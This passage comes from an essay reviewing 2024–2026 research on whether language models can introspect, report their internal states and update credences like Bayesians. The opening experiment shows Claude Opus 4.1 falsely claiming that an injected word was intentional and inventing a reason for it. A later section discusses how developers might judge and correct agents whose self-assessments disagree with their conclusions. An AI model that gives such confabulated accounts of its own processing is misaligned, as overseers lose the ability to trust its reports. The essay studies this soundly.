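In another experiment, Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to respond to a sentence with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that it was an accident. But when he also injected "bread" into the activations before the word, the model often said the word was intentional and invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the word had no such effect. The model's claim that it meant the word therefore seems to depend on its earlier activations, as grounding requires, but the claim is false because Lindsey chose the word.

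He ran these experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures don't describe later Claude models.

### Detecting a change but not its content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. They scored detecting an injection separately from naming the concept. Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent answers at the best layer, but it named the right concept in no more than 14% at any layer. For Llama, the figures were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, although there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

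When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect their mistakes to be related to it, such as "flour" for "bread".

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but not what it was. On their account, a model names the right concept because the injection keeps pushing its text towards that concept. They tested this by stopping the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began its answer. Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been at the middle or later layers. The timing also fits their account, since "apple" typically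 appeared about 12 words into an answer, while correct names came later, after about 43 words when the injection was at layer 35.

This partly supports Lindsey. Qwen often reported the injection in the first word of its answer, before it had written any text to infer one from. Lindsey also thinks noticing the injection is the interesting part, since a model influenced by an injected concept would be expected to talk about it. But if Lederman and Mahowald are right and the same is true of Claude, then in the 20% of Lindsey's trials that succeeded, Claude really detected the injection but got the concept's name from somewhere else.

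Lederman and Mahowald's controls also show that injecting a concept can itself cause false alarms, which a test will miss if it measures false alarms only without an injection. At many layers, the injection made Qwen as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength where this didn't happen, Qwen claimed in 29% of coherent answers to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported its own injection more often than it said yes to any of these questions at that layer, so Lederman and Mahowald think some of its detection is real.

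A model that detects an anomaly may not be introspecting. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) mentions evidence that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a manipulation of their input. It therefore compares each report with one made after a sham intervention, one made after a random disturbance of similar impact, and one from an observer that sees only the text.

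To check that its test can recognize accurate reports, it also uses a model trained to detect injections. That model scores 5.15 on d′, a standard measure of how well an observer distinguishes a signal from its absence. It is calculated by converting the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into positions on a normal curve and subtracting the second from the first. The anxious agent, with rates of 0.9 and 0.2, would score about 2.1. A hit rate of 99.5% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, for example, would give a score of 5.15. Models can evidently learn to report this kind of state very well, so poor results from untrained models don't show that the task is impossible.

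### How a change becomes a report

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose answers can be scored without interpretation. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens. The researchers inject a concept at one of these or at none, and the model has to answer with the label of the affected token or "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't use its own earlier output as evidence.

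Their results appear below with those from the earlier experiments. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | What counts as correct | Correct after an injection | False alarms without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Reports an injection and names the concept | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | Reports an injection | up to 54% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Reports an injection | up to 32% | 0 of 50 |
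| Qwen3-4B | Picks the right token | 54% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Picks the right token | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Picks the right token | 66% | 12% |

The last three models are much smaller than the others, but their higher scores don't mean that they introspect better, because Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that gave the best results for each model and then kept only the 300 concepts that it located most accurately. The scores are also averages over six ways of labelling the tokens. Llama 3.1 8B had a false-alarm rate of 3% when the labels were the letters A to J in order, and 87% when they were the digits 0 to 9 in shuffled order. The model's internal state differed only because it had read different labels, so the model has no single error rate.

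Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that produce the report, concentrating on attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another. One group, the gate heads, influences whether the model reports a change at all. A later group of only one or two router heads helps select the position. When the researchers replaced the gate heads' output with that from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even if the router heads still had the right position.

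So a model can contain accurate information about its state and still fail to report it. In trials where models denied an injection, Lederman and Mahowald also found that the odds of "yes" against "no" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, but later layers suppressed this difference. The anxious agent could go wrong similarly, by misreading a correct verdict.

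*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a more extreme case. The researchers injected a state that represents pain. It changed the model's behaviour, and they could still detect it in the activations at the point where the model forms its answer. They could train the model to name the state without error, but without such training, none of their ways of asking produced more reports of pain than matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. Low hit rates therefore don't show that a state is absent or has no effect on the model's behaviour.

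Making a model report injected thoughts more often doesn't always make its reports more accurate. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, identifies a direction in the activations that makes a model more likely to report an injected thought. Adding this direction restored correct reports with one prompt, but with a prompt adapted from Lindsey's, the model reported more injections without identifying the concepts. Including an image also caused the model to mistake the source of a concept, often by reporting the injected concept as something visible in the image.

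### When the question changes the state

Injection is artificial, and a more ordinary way to learn about a model's state is to ask the model to rate it with a number. Anthropic, for example, has asked models to rate their own sentiment as part of its welfare assessments. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested such ratings on eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with another model that played the user.

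Martorell and Bianchi measured four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For each state they built a probe, a direction in the model's activations that separates, for example, its answers when told to be happy from its answers when told to be sad. After each response, they asked the model to rate the state from 0 to 9, then removed the question so it wouldn't affect the rest of the conversation. They read the probe during the response and again after the question, just before the model gave its rating.

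The ratings were only weakly related to the state before the question. Over a conversation, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average, while the probe scores for these states fell. Even in cases where the rating had a clear positive relationship with the probe score from before the question, that score explained only 2% of the variation in ratings. Probe scores from after the question explained about 14% in such cases.

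Asking the model to rate its internal state shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from their values after an ordinary user message. Without a rating question in between, the scores at the start of consecutive responses had a correlation of about 0.5. The correlation between the score after a rating question and the score after the user's real next message was only 0.12. So the model's rating describes, at best, a state that the question helped to create. Martorell and Bianchi point out that people's emotions can also change when they report them.

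A question about the length of the model's last response shifted the scores just as much, although it didn't mention feelings, so it is doubtful that the model became happier or sadder when asked about its happiness. The probes may be responding partly to the model being about to output a single digit. Either way, the rating is a poor guide to what the probes showed a moment earlier.

Two tests suggest that the probes measure the intended states. Adding a probe's direction to the activations changed the model's responses in the way an independent judge would expect, and instructing the model to express a state moved the probe score in the right direction in all 32 combinations of model and state. Adding the direction while the model gave its rating also changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32. The ratings therefore depend on these states to some extent, but often on the wrong one.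 The rating was more closely related to the state in question than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and larger models did no better.

This adds a problem for an agent that updates on its introspective verdicts. The anxious agent's error rates in the earlier example rested on the assumption that introspecting doesn't change how anxious it is. If it does, the agent needs to know how its verdict relates to its anxiety before it introspected, and an error rate measured afterwards could be badly misleading.

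### Training models to report on themselves

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, asks models questions about their internal states that have definite answers, which avoids the dispute over what a probe measures. He distinguishes proprioception, the sense of where one's body is, from introspection because proprioception has its own receptors and other people can check its accuracy. His main example is models that contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to a few of them. He asks the model which expert a particular layer ranked highest for a particular word. Each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 experts, so a random guess would be right 1 time in 256.

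There is no reason to expect a model to be able to answer questions about its internal states without training. Geiping trained several models to do so, mostly a small one, LFM2.5-8B-A1B. Because training also changes which experts the model uses, he took each correct answer from the same run of the model that he was training on. Otherwise the model would have learned to describe an earlier version of itself. Training worked for most types of question, including which next word the model gave the highest probability and how uncertain it was. It did not work for questions about what share of the total weight went to the leading expert.

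It is less clear whether the trained models read their state or infer it from the text. Geiping tested this with cases where two experts are almost tied and tiny rounding differences decide which one comes first. The text is the same whichever expert comes first, so only access to the actual outcome could reveal which one did. The trained models accurately named one of the two experts, but they did no better than chance at choosing between them. When Geiping artificially changed which experts were chosen, the models' answers remained better than chance except when a random expert replaced the top one. The models may be reporting which experts are likely to rank highest rather than which one did, though replacing the top expert at random also disrupts the computation the model needs for its answer.

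In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found that accurate self-reports can appear without training in self-report. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, chooses between washing machines by weighting noise, price and three other features. The researchers picked the weights at random and never stated them, so the model had to learn them from examples of the choices. In separate conversations, they asked it to state the weights.

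Researchers compared a model's stated weights with the weights that best explained its choices. Early in training, the model already chose well, and the weights behind its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights but only 0.25 with its stated weights. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well without ever reporting their weights accurately, and the reports of the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions were negatively correlated with their choices. Skill at a task therefore doesn't show that a model can accurately describe how it does the task.

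Atkinson and colleagues suspected that the later model reports accurately because it uses the same information for choosing and for reporting. In 32 pairs of models trained on one further character each, they measured how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means that the same parts matter in the same proportions, the similarity between the two tasks averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Researchers could use this measure to identify trustworthy reporters without checking what they report. However, all the accurate models began from the later stage of training and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier stage, so part of the gap could come from other differences between the stages.

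### Self-knowledge or similarity?

A model's weights for washing machines are a lasting disposition rather than a passing state, and Lindsey prefers to call accurate reports of dispositions self-modelling. Much of the earlier debate was about self-modelling. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and another to predict the first model's behaviour from the same kind of data. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which they took as evidence of privileged access.

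*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) questions this interpretation. The study tested 21 open models without training them further. For example, it asked each model which sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the model assigned to those sentences, which directly measure what it has learned about language. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

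That study offers similarity as an alternative explanation for successful self-prediction. Models with similar designs and training predict one another well, and a model is most similar to itself. According to Lindsey, the study found no further advantage for self-prediction after accounting for this similarity. He still thinks that a model has privileged access to the abstractions it has learned, but agrees that good self-prediction doesn't show that it is aware of its own processing.

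In contrast, the newer *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that, overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The models tested included Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, with no special training and no reasoning before answering. In one task, a model predicted a particular word of the answer it would give to a prompt. In another, it predicted which option it would choose after thinking over an ethical dilemma.

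This result holds across more tasks than Binder and colleagues used, but it doesn't rule out the similarity explanation. If a model resembles itself more than it resembles the others, we would expect it to predict its own behaviour better than they do on average, even if it uses the same method to predict theirs. A better test would compare the model with near-copies of itself to see whether any advantage remains.

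The same paper reports that when GPT-5.2 has to predict its considered choice in a dilemma, its prediction is closer to that choice than its immediate opinion is. Naphade and colleagues infer that the model has access to how it will behave in the long run. But in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the text of the dilemma, and they suggest that this leads to a more careful analysis. If so, asking for a prediction may improve the answer by making the model consider more of the dilemma, which requires no self-knowledge.

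## Whether the question applies to language models

A language model can misreport its internal states without doubting its own introspection. To doubt it, the model would need credences about those states, evidence that bears on them, and some way of getting from old credences to new ones. Several things in a language model could count as its credences, its evidence, or its way of updating, and the choice between them can change the conclusion about how well the model updates.

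### Looking for the credences

Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that when researchers say how confident a model is, they generally mean it literally. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may not work.

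The simplest way to measure a language model's credence is to ask for it. A model might say that it is 75% sure that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. But it samples its words at random from a weighted set of options, so this is only one of several figures it could have given. Keeling and Street also do not count such answers as evidence that credences exist, because a model trained to imitate human writing would talk about its confidence whether or not it had any. Asking a hundred times and looking at the spread of answers addresses the randomness but not Keeling and Street's objection.

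Researchers can also read the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, but it is unclear how to turn probabilities of words into a credence in a proposition. Suppose that when asked whether Fincher directed the film, a model gives 0.40 to "Yes", 0.20 to "yes", 0.10 to "sure", 0.20 to "No", 0.08 to "probably" and 0.02 to irrelevant words. Its credence might be 0.40 (counting only "Yes"), 0.70 (counting every affirmative) or 0.78 (affirmatives as a share of affirmatives and denials). Keeling and Street reject all three. Even the last ignores "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine the 0.08 with the word's meaning. Rewording the question can also change the probabilities.

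The temperature setting can also change the credence attributed to a model. When a model chooses between two answers, a probability of 0.95 at a temperature of 1 becomes 0.71 at 3.3. Keeling and Street suggest that 1 is the least arbitrary choice, since developers typically use it in training. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) instead used 3.3 for Google's Gemma 3 12B, because the model's confidence then best matched how often it was right. Both choices are reasonable, but they result in very different credences for the same model.

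Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking inside the model. The traditional way to find out someone's credences is to offer bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. They propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things we would expect the model to know.
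- Coherence: it roughly obeys the laws of logic or probability, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, when producing its output.

Sceptics object that a language model only predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this objection confuses what a model is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but people still keep track of many truths. A model could likewise keep track of what is true because doing so helps it predict text.

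The evidence for such representations is mixed so far. Researchers have trained probes that use a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. But when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", one kind of probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Keeling and Street point out that even a successful probe might detect something other than belief, such as a desire that happened to correlate with the truth.

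### Evidence and updating in a model

The obvious candidate for a model's evidence is the text in its context, meaning the conversation so far. If the evidence is the exact text, it is transparent in the sense used earlier, because the context always contains exactly one sequence of tokens. This gives the model an advantage over a person looking at an unmarked clock. The model loses this advantage if its evidence is whatever information it extracts from the text. For example, it might extract the fact that an adviser disagreed with it but not how reliable the adviser was.

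There is also a sense in which every language model conditionalizes automatically. The probability it gives to a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each successive token. If A and B are the next two tokens after a text s, then:

P(B | s, A) = P(A, B | s) / P(A | s)

Adding a passage A to a language model's context conditionalizes the model's probabilities for the rest of the text. This follows from how we define the probability of a passage, so it is true even of an untrained model. It doesn't show whether the model's credence in a proposition about the world, if it has one, changes as it should.

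A model also changes during training, when an algorithm adjusts its parameters. Herrmann and Levinstein distinguish this from learning within a conversation, which doesn't change the parameters and usually doesn't carry over to the next conversation. They doubt that we should expect much stability during training. They think it may be reasonable to require some coherence over time within a conversation, but they don't require a model to conditionalize in order to have beliefs.

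### Testing the updates

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures how closely models follow Bayes' rule when they receive evidence in context. Under the rule, evidence should change the log-odds between two hypotheses by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. For the anxious agent's verdict "anxious", this is the logarithm of 4.5. The study's measure, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, is the correlation between the changes that Bayes' rule predicts and those the model makes. Across models from five families, the coefficient was higher for larger models and for those that did better on standard benchmarks.

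This is evidence that capable models update in a more Bayesian way, but a correlation doesn't show whether the updates are the right size. A model whose log-odds always moved twice as far as they should would still have a perfect correlation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the same coefficient to games in which players must infer hidden facts, such as the value of a card, and calculates it separately for models' verbal and internal beliefs. The separation matters here because a model could update well internally and still report its credences badly.

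Other researchers test for Reflection, which statisticians call the martingale property. If a model satisfies it, the model's current confidence doesn't predict which way its confidence will change. *Martingale Score* (2025) compares a model's confidence at the beginning of its output with its confidence at the end, after it has reasoned or taken in further evidence. Another language model judges how confident the text is. The paper uses the term "belief entrenchment" for cases where high initial confidence tends to rise and low initial confidence tends to fall.

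An agent could fail this test without violating conditionalization. Zollman and Dorst's agent with the coin violates Reflection even though, on an externalist view, she conditionalizes on what she learns. An agent with badly calibrated priors could also fail. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.9 in each of 100 claims, of which 60 are true, and then learns the truth about all of them. Her average credence falls from 0.9 to 0.6. A researcher could have predicted the fall, but she couldn't have predicted it from her own credences, and she conditionalized every time. When a model has only been reasoning, it has received no new evidence from outside, so an ideal Bayesian in its position would not have changed its credences.

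Errors in measuring a model's beliefs also bias the result, whether the estimates come from a judge or from the model's actions, as *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) explains. Suppose a model's credences never change, but we measure each of them twice with independent errors. Whenever the first measurement is too high, the second will probably be lower, so the model will appear to have overreacted. If the variance of the errors is a quarter of the variance of the true credences, regressing the measured change on the first measurement will give a slope of −0.2, although the correct slope is 0.

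*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests models without using a judge. In one experiment, the researchers gave models 100 observations about an imaginary disease, had them generate 50 more, and repeated this 80 times. They then compared the results with those of a Bayesian reference model. The test is valid only if the model cannot distinguish the observations it generated from the original data. A self-report does not meet this condition, because the conversation marks it as the model's own.

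Kumaran and colleagues show how much it can matter whether a model sees its own earlier answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city in each of 2,000 questions, and recorded its confidence in its answer. They then asked again, sometimes including advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. In half the conditions Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx". This experiment is impossible with people because they would remember their first answer.

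With its first answer hidden and no advice, Gemma's final confidence almost exactly matched a Bayesian's. When the answer was visible, its confidence was too high by an average of 0.21, although it had learned nothing new about the city. The first answer came from the same model and the same question, so counting it as fresh evidence is the mistake that Garber warned about. Gemma wasn't merely copying, because in an easier task, saying which of two numbers was even, it corrected about three-quarters of the wrong answers that the researchers had attributed to it.

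Gemma also gave contrary advice too much weight. With its first answer hidden, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule required when the adviser disagreed, but only 1.095 times as far when the adviser agreed. The overreaction also shows in how often it changed its answer. When an adviser disagrees, a Bayesian should switch only if her confidence in her own answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy:

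| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which a Bayesian switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma thus treated an adviser that was no better than a coin toss as if it were right 77% of the time. The choice of temperature doesn't explain this overreaction. At a temperature of 1, Gemma's log-odds would be 3.3 times as large, but the change Bayes' rule requires would stay the same, so the overreaction would look larger.

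Kumaran and colleagues found the same two tendencies in GPT-4o. Both models are older, and the results on size and capability suggest that newer ones may do better. People also violate Bayes' rule, but few philosophers conclude from this that people have no credences. So these failures are much stronger evidence that models are poor Bayesians than that they lack credences.

### How much a self-report should change a credence

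If someone asks Qwen3-235B whether researchers have injected a concept into its activations, its "yes" or "no" becomes part of the conversation. The person can easily read this answer, and so can the model as it processes the rest of the text, but the answer may be false.

In the injection experiments described earlier, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent answers when there was one, and in none of 30 control trials. A "yes" would prove that there was an injection if Qwen's false-alarm rate were zero, but 30 trials are too few to establish that. A model with a false-alarm rate of 9.5% would have a one-in-twenty chance of producing no false alarms in 30 trials. Someone who initially considered every false-alarm rate equally likely should now expect a rate of 1 in 32, or about 3%. The table starts from a credence of 0.3, as in the anxiety example, and also includes the experiment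 in which Claude Opus 4.1 answered a vaguer question about whether it was experiencing anything unusual.

| Report | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Credence after "yes" | Credence after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no false alarms ever | 0.54 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Qwen, expected rate | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Qwen, pessimistic rate | 0.54 | 0.095 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Opus 4.1, vaguer question | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

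The strength of Qwen's "yes" as evidence depends mostly on how many control trials the researchers ran. Its "no" is weaker evidence than the anxious agent's, which lowered the credence to 0.05, because Qwen misses nearly half the injections even under the best conditions tested. The final credence also depends on the prior. If only one conversation in a thousand involved an injection, a "yes" would raise the credence to just 0.6% at the pessimistic rate.

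The instrument model fits well for a person reading the conversation. "Yes" and "no" form a partition if the language model has to choose one, the reader can be certain which it chose, and researchers can measure the error rates. But the reader has to use error rates for the same question in the same format, because changing only the labels raised one language model's false-alarm rate from 3% to 87%.

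When the model reads its own answer, however, it may still have access to the activations that led to it. If so, reading "yes" might give it no new information and shouldn't change its credence. If it has lost that access, it should use the rates in the table, but it has no obvious way of knowing them. A developer could state them in the prompt, but when Kumaran and colleagues did this for their fictitious adviser, Gemma still didn't weigh the advice correctly. The single word also loses information, because "yes" looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

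Ratings of mood fit the instrument model less well than reports of injection do. Martorell and Bianchi found that asking for the rating changes the state that their probes measure. They also asked models to rate the user's state and, in the third person, the assistant's. A model's rating of itself was related almost as closely to its rating of the user (standardized associations of 0.27 to 0.38) as to its rating of the assistant (0.31 to 0.44). A model's rating of itself may therefore partly reflect the mood of the conversation rather than the model's own state.

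We also cannot treat a model's ratings of different states as independent measurements. Its ratings of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity tended to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.23, while the corresponding probe scores did not. An observer who updated on all four ratings as if they were independent could count whatever they have in common four times.

### Agolli's argument

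A model's self-assessment could also draw on less information than the rest of the model uses. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) describes an AI agent that examines some software and correctly concludes that it has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, without pointing to any error. The evaluator is wrong this time. The agent's self-assessment incorporates the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion. It is then epistemically akratic, meaning it believes something while also believing that its evidence doesn't justify that belief.

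A developer could prevent this with a veto, a rule that drops every conclusion the self-assessment rejects. The best defence of the veto is that warnings are usually right and the agent can't tell which ones are wrong. Aisha is in the same position when she learns about her hypoxia. Agolli replies that this defence may fail for AI agents. He distinguishes three kinds of information: what a system contains, which someone could recover by examining its internal states; what it uses to decide which conclusions to keep; and what is available to its self-assessment. If an agent uses a signal about the quality of its reasoning that its self-assessment can't draw on, it may be able to tell good warnings from bad ones without being able to report that it can.

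Agolli illustrates this with 1,000 conclusions that have each drawn a warning of defective reasoning. The warning is accurate in 900 cases, and the reasoning was sound in the other 100. Keeping a sound conclusion scores +1, keeping a defective one scores −1, and dropping either scores 0. The internal signal is present in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the defective ones. An agent that keeps only the conclusions with the signal scores 95 − 45 = 50, whereas one that obeys every warning drops them all and scores 0.

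Agolli then gives the self-assessment some information of its own, such as the result of a fallible check:

| | Well-founded | Ill-founded | Share well-founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal present, check favourable | 38 | 1 | 97% |
| Signal present, check unfavourable | 57 | 44 | 56% |
| No signal, check favourable | 2 | 19 | 10% |
| No signal, check unfavourable | 3 | 836 | 0.4% |

The self-assessment depends only on the check. It approves a conclusion when the check is favourable, and it is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But the veto changes the outcome only in the 101 cases in the second row, where the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of them. Imposing the veto therefore lowers the agent's score from 50 to 37. The self-assessment still identifies the conclusions most in need of verification, so Agolli doesn't conclude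 that the agent should ignore it. If each verification deducts 0.2 from the score, verifying those 101 conclusions before reporting them raises the value of the reports from 13 to 36.8.

This is compatible with conditionalization. An observer who could see both the signal and the check would conditionalize on both and reach the percentages in the last column. If the self-assessment also used the signal, the 101 disputed conclusions would pass it and the akrasia would disappear. This kind of conflict can arise when one part of a system has to judge conclusions without all the evidence that another part uses.

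How much the agent gains depends on how good the signal is. Agolli cites work by Orgad and colleagues in which a probe scored 0.85 at distinguishing a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, while asking the model scored 0.74. On this scale 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the signal's strength follows a normal curve of the same width in sound and defective cases, the signal in Agolli's example would score about 0.99.

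A signal scoring 0.85 could still beat the policy of obeying every warning, but only with a strict cut-off. At the best cut-off, the agent would keep about 22 well-founded conclusions and between 11 and 12 ill-founded ones, for a score of about 11. With a looser cut-off that kept 80 well-founded conclusions, it would also keep about 240 ill-founded ones and score −160. If the warnings were right 95% of the time instead of 90%, even the signal in Agolli's example would only break even.

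Agolli also cites Kumaran and colleagues, who show that models use their confidence when deciding whether to keep an answer. But Gemma usually gave up an answer in which it was 75% confident when an adviser no better than chance disagreed, which is a poor way to tell good warnings from bad ones. Agolli acknowledges that these studies measure whether answers are correct, not whether the reasoning was sound, and that none shows a model using such a signal after a credible warning while its self-assessment has no access to that signal. To test for this, he proposes changing the signal to see whether only the agent's conclusions change, and then changing the evaluator's record to see whether only the agent's self-assessment changes.

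Another part of his argument doesn't depend on how good the signal is. Two hypothetical groups of agents each keep 140 out of 1,000 conclusions, even though their self-assessments reject everything. In one group, 95 of the 140 are well-founded, so following the self-assessment would lower the score from 50 to 0. In the other, only 45 are, so following it would raise the score from −50 to 0. Both groups disagree with their self-assessments equally often, so a developer can't tell from the disagreement alone which to correct. Rewarding agreement doesn't help either, since a model could earn the reward by learning to approve whatever it already believes.

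### Three possible answers

The question about uncertain introspection may not apply to language models, because they may have no credences to update. The best evidence for this is that a stable prior is hard to find. If a model's probability for a proposition depends on the wording of the question and on a temperature that the user selects, there may be no fact about what it believed before the evidence arrived, and so no update to assess. That would be a good reason to stop attributing credences to that model. But better measurement might reveal a stable internal representation, which would have to meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria to count as a belief.

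For the question to apply unchanged to a language model, the model would at least need credences about its own states, not only about the outside world, and it would have to be clear whose credences they were. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses forecasting questions to check whether a model's probabilities are open to a Dutch book, and treats coherence within a single chat as a weaker requirement than coherence in general. That distinction bears on whose credences they are, because a model that was coherent only within each chat would look more like many short-lived agents with different opinions than like one agent with unstable opinions. Models also tend to rate themselves much as they rate the user, which is another reason to doubt that the question applies, because an agent uncertain about its own mind has to distinguish that mind from other people's.

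The remaining answer, which currently has the best support, is that the question applies only to how people should design these systems and interpret their reports. A developer can conditionalize on a model's "yes" using measured error rates, whether or not the model believes anything. Agolli says that his design argument would still hold if the "belief" and the "self-assessment" were just the outputs of two processes. Isaacs and Russell's comparison with designing a robot applies almost literally, since developers can measure a model's errors and then decide how it should respond to its own reports.

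The design answer leaves open whether a model that responds badly to its own reports is irrational or just badly built. Researchers could investigate this by telling a model its measured hit and false-alarm rates, letting it read its own "yes", and checking whether a belief-like representation of the reported state changes by the amount that Bayes' rule requires. If the representation changed by that amount across many states and wordings, the case for applying the question unchanged would be much stronger.
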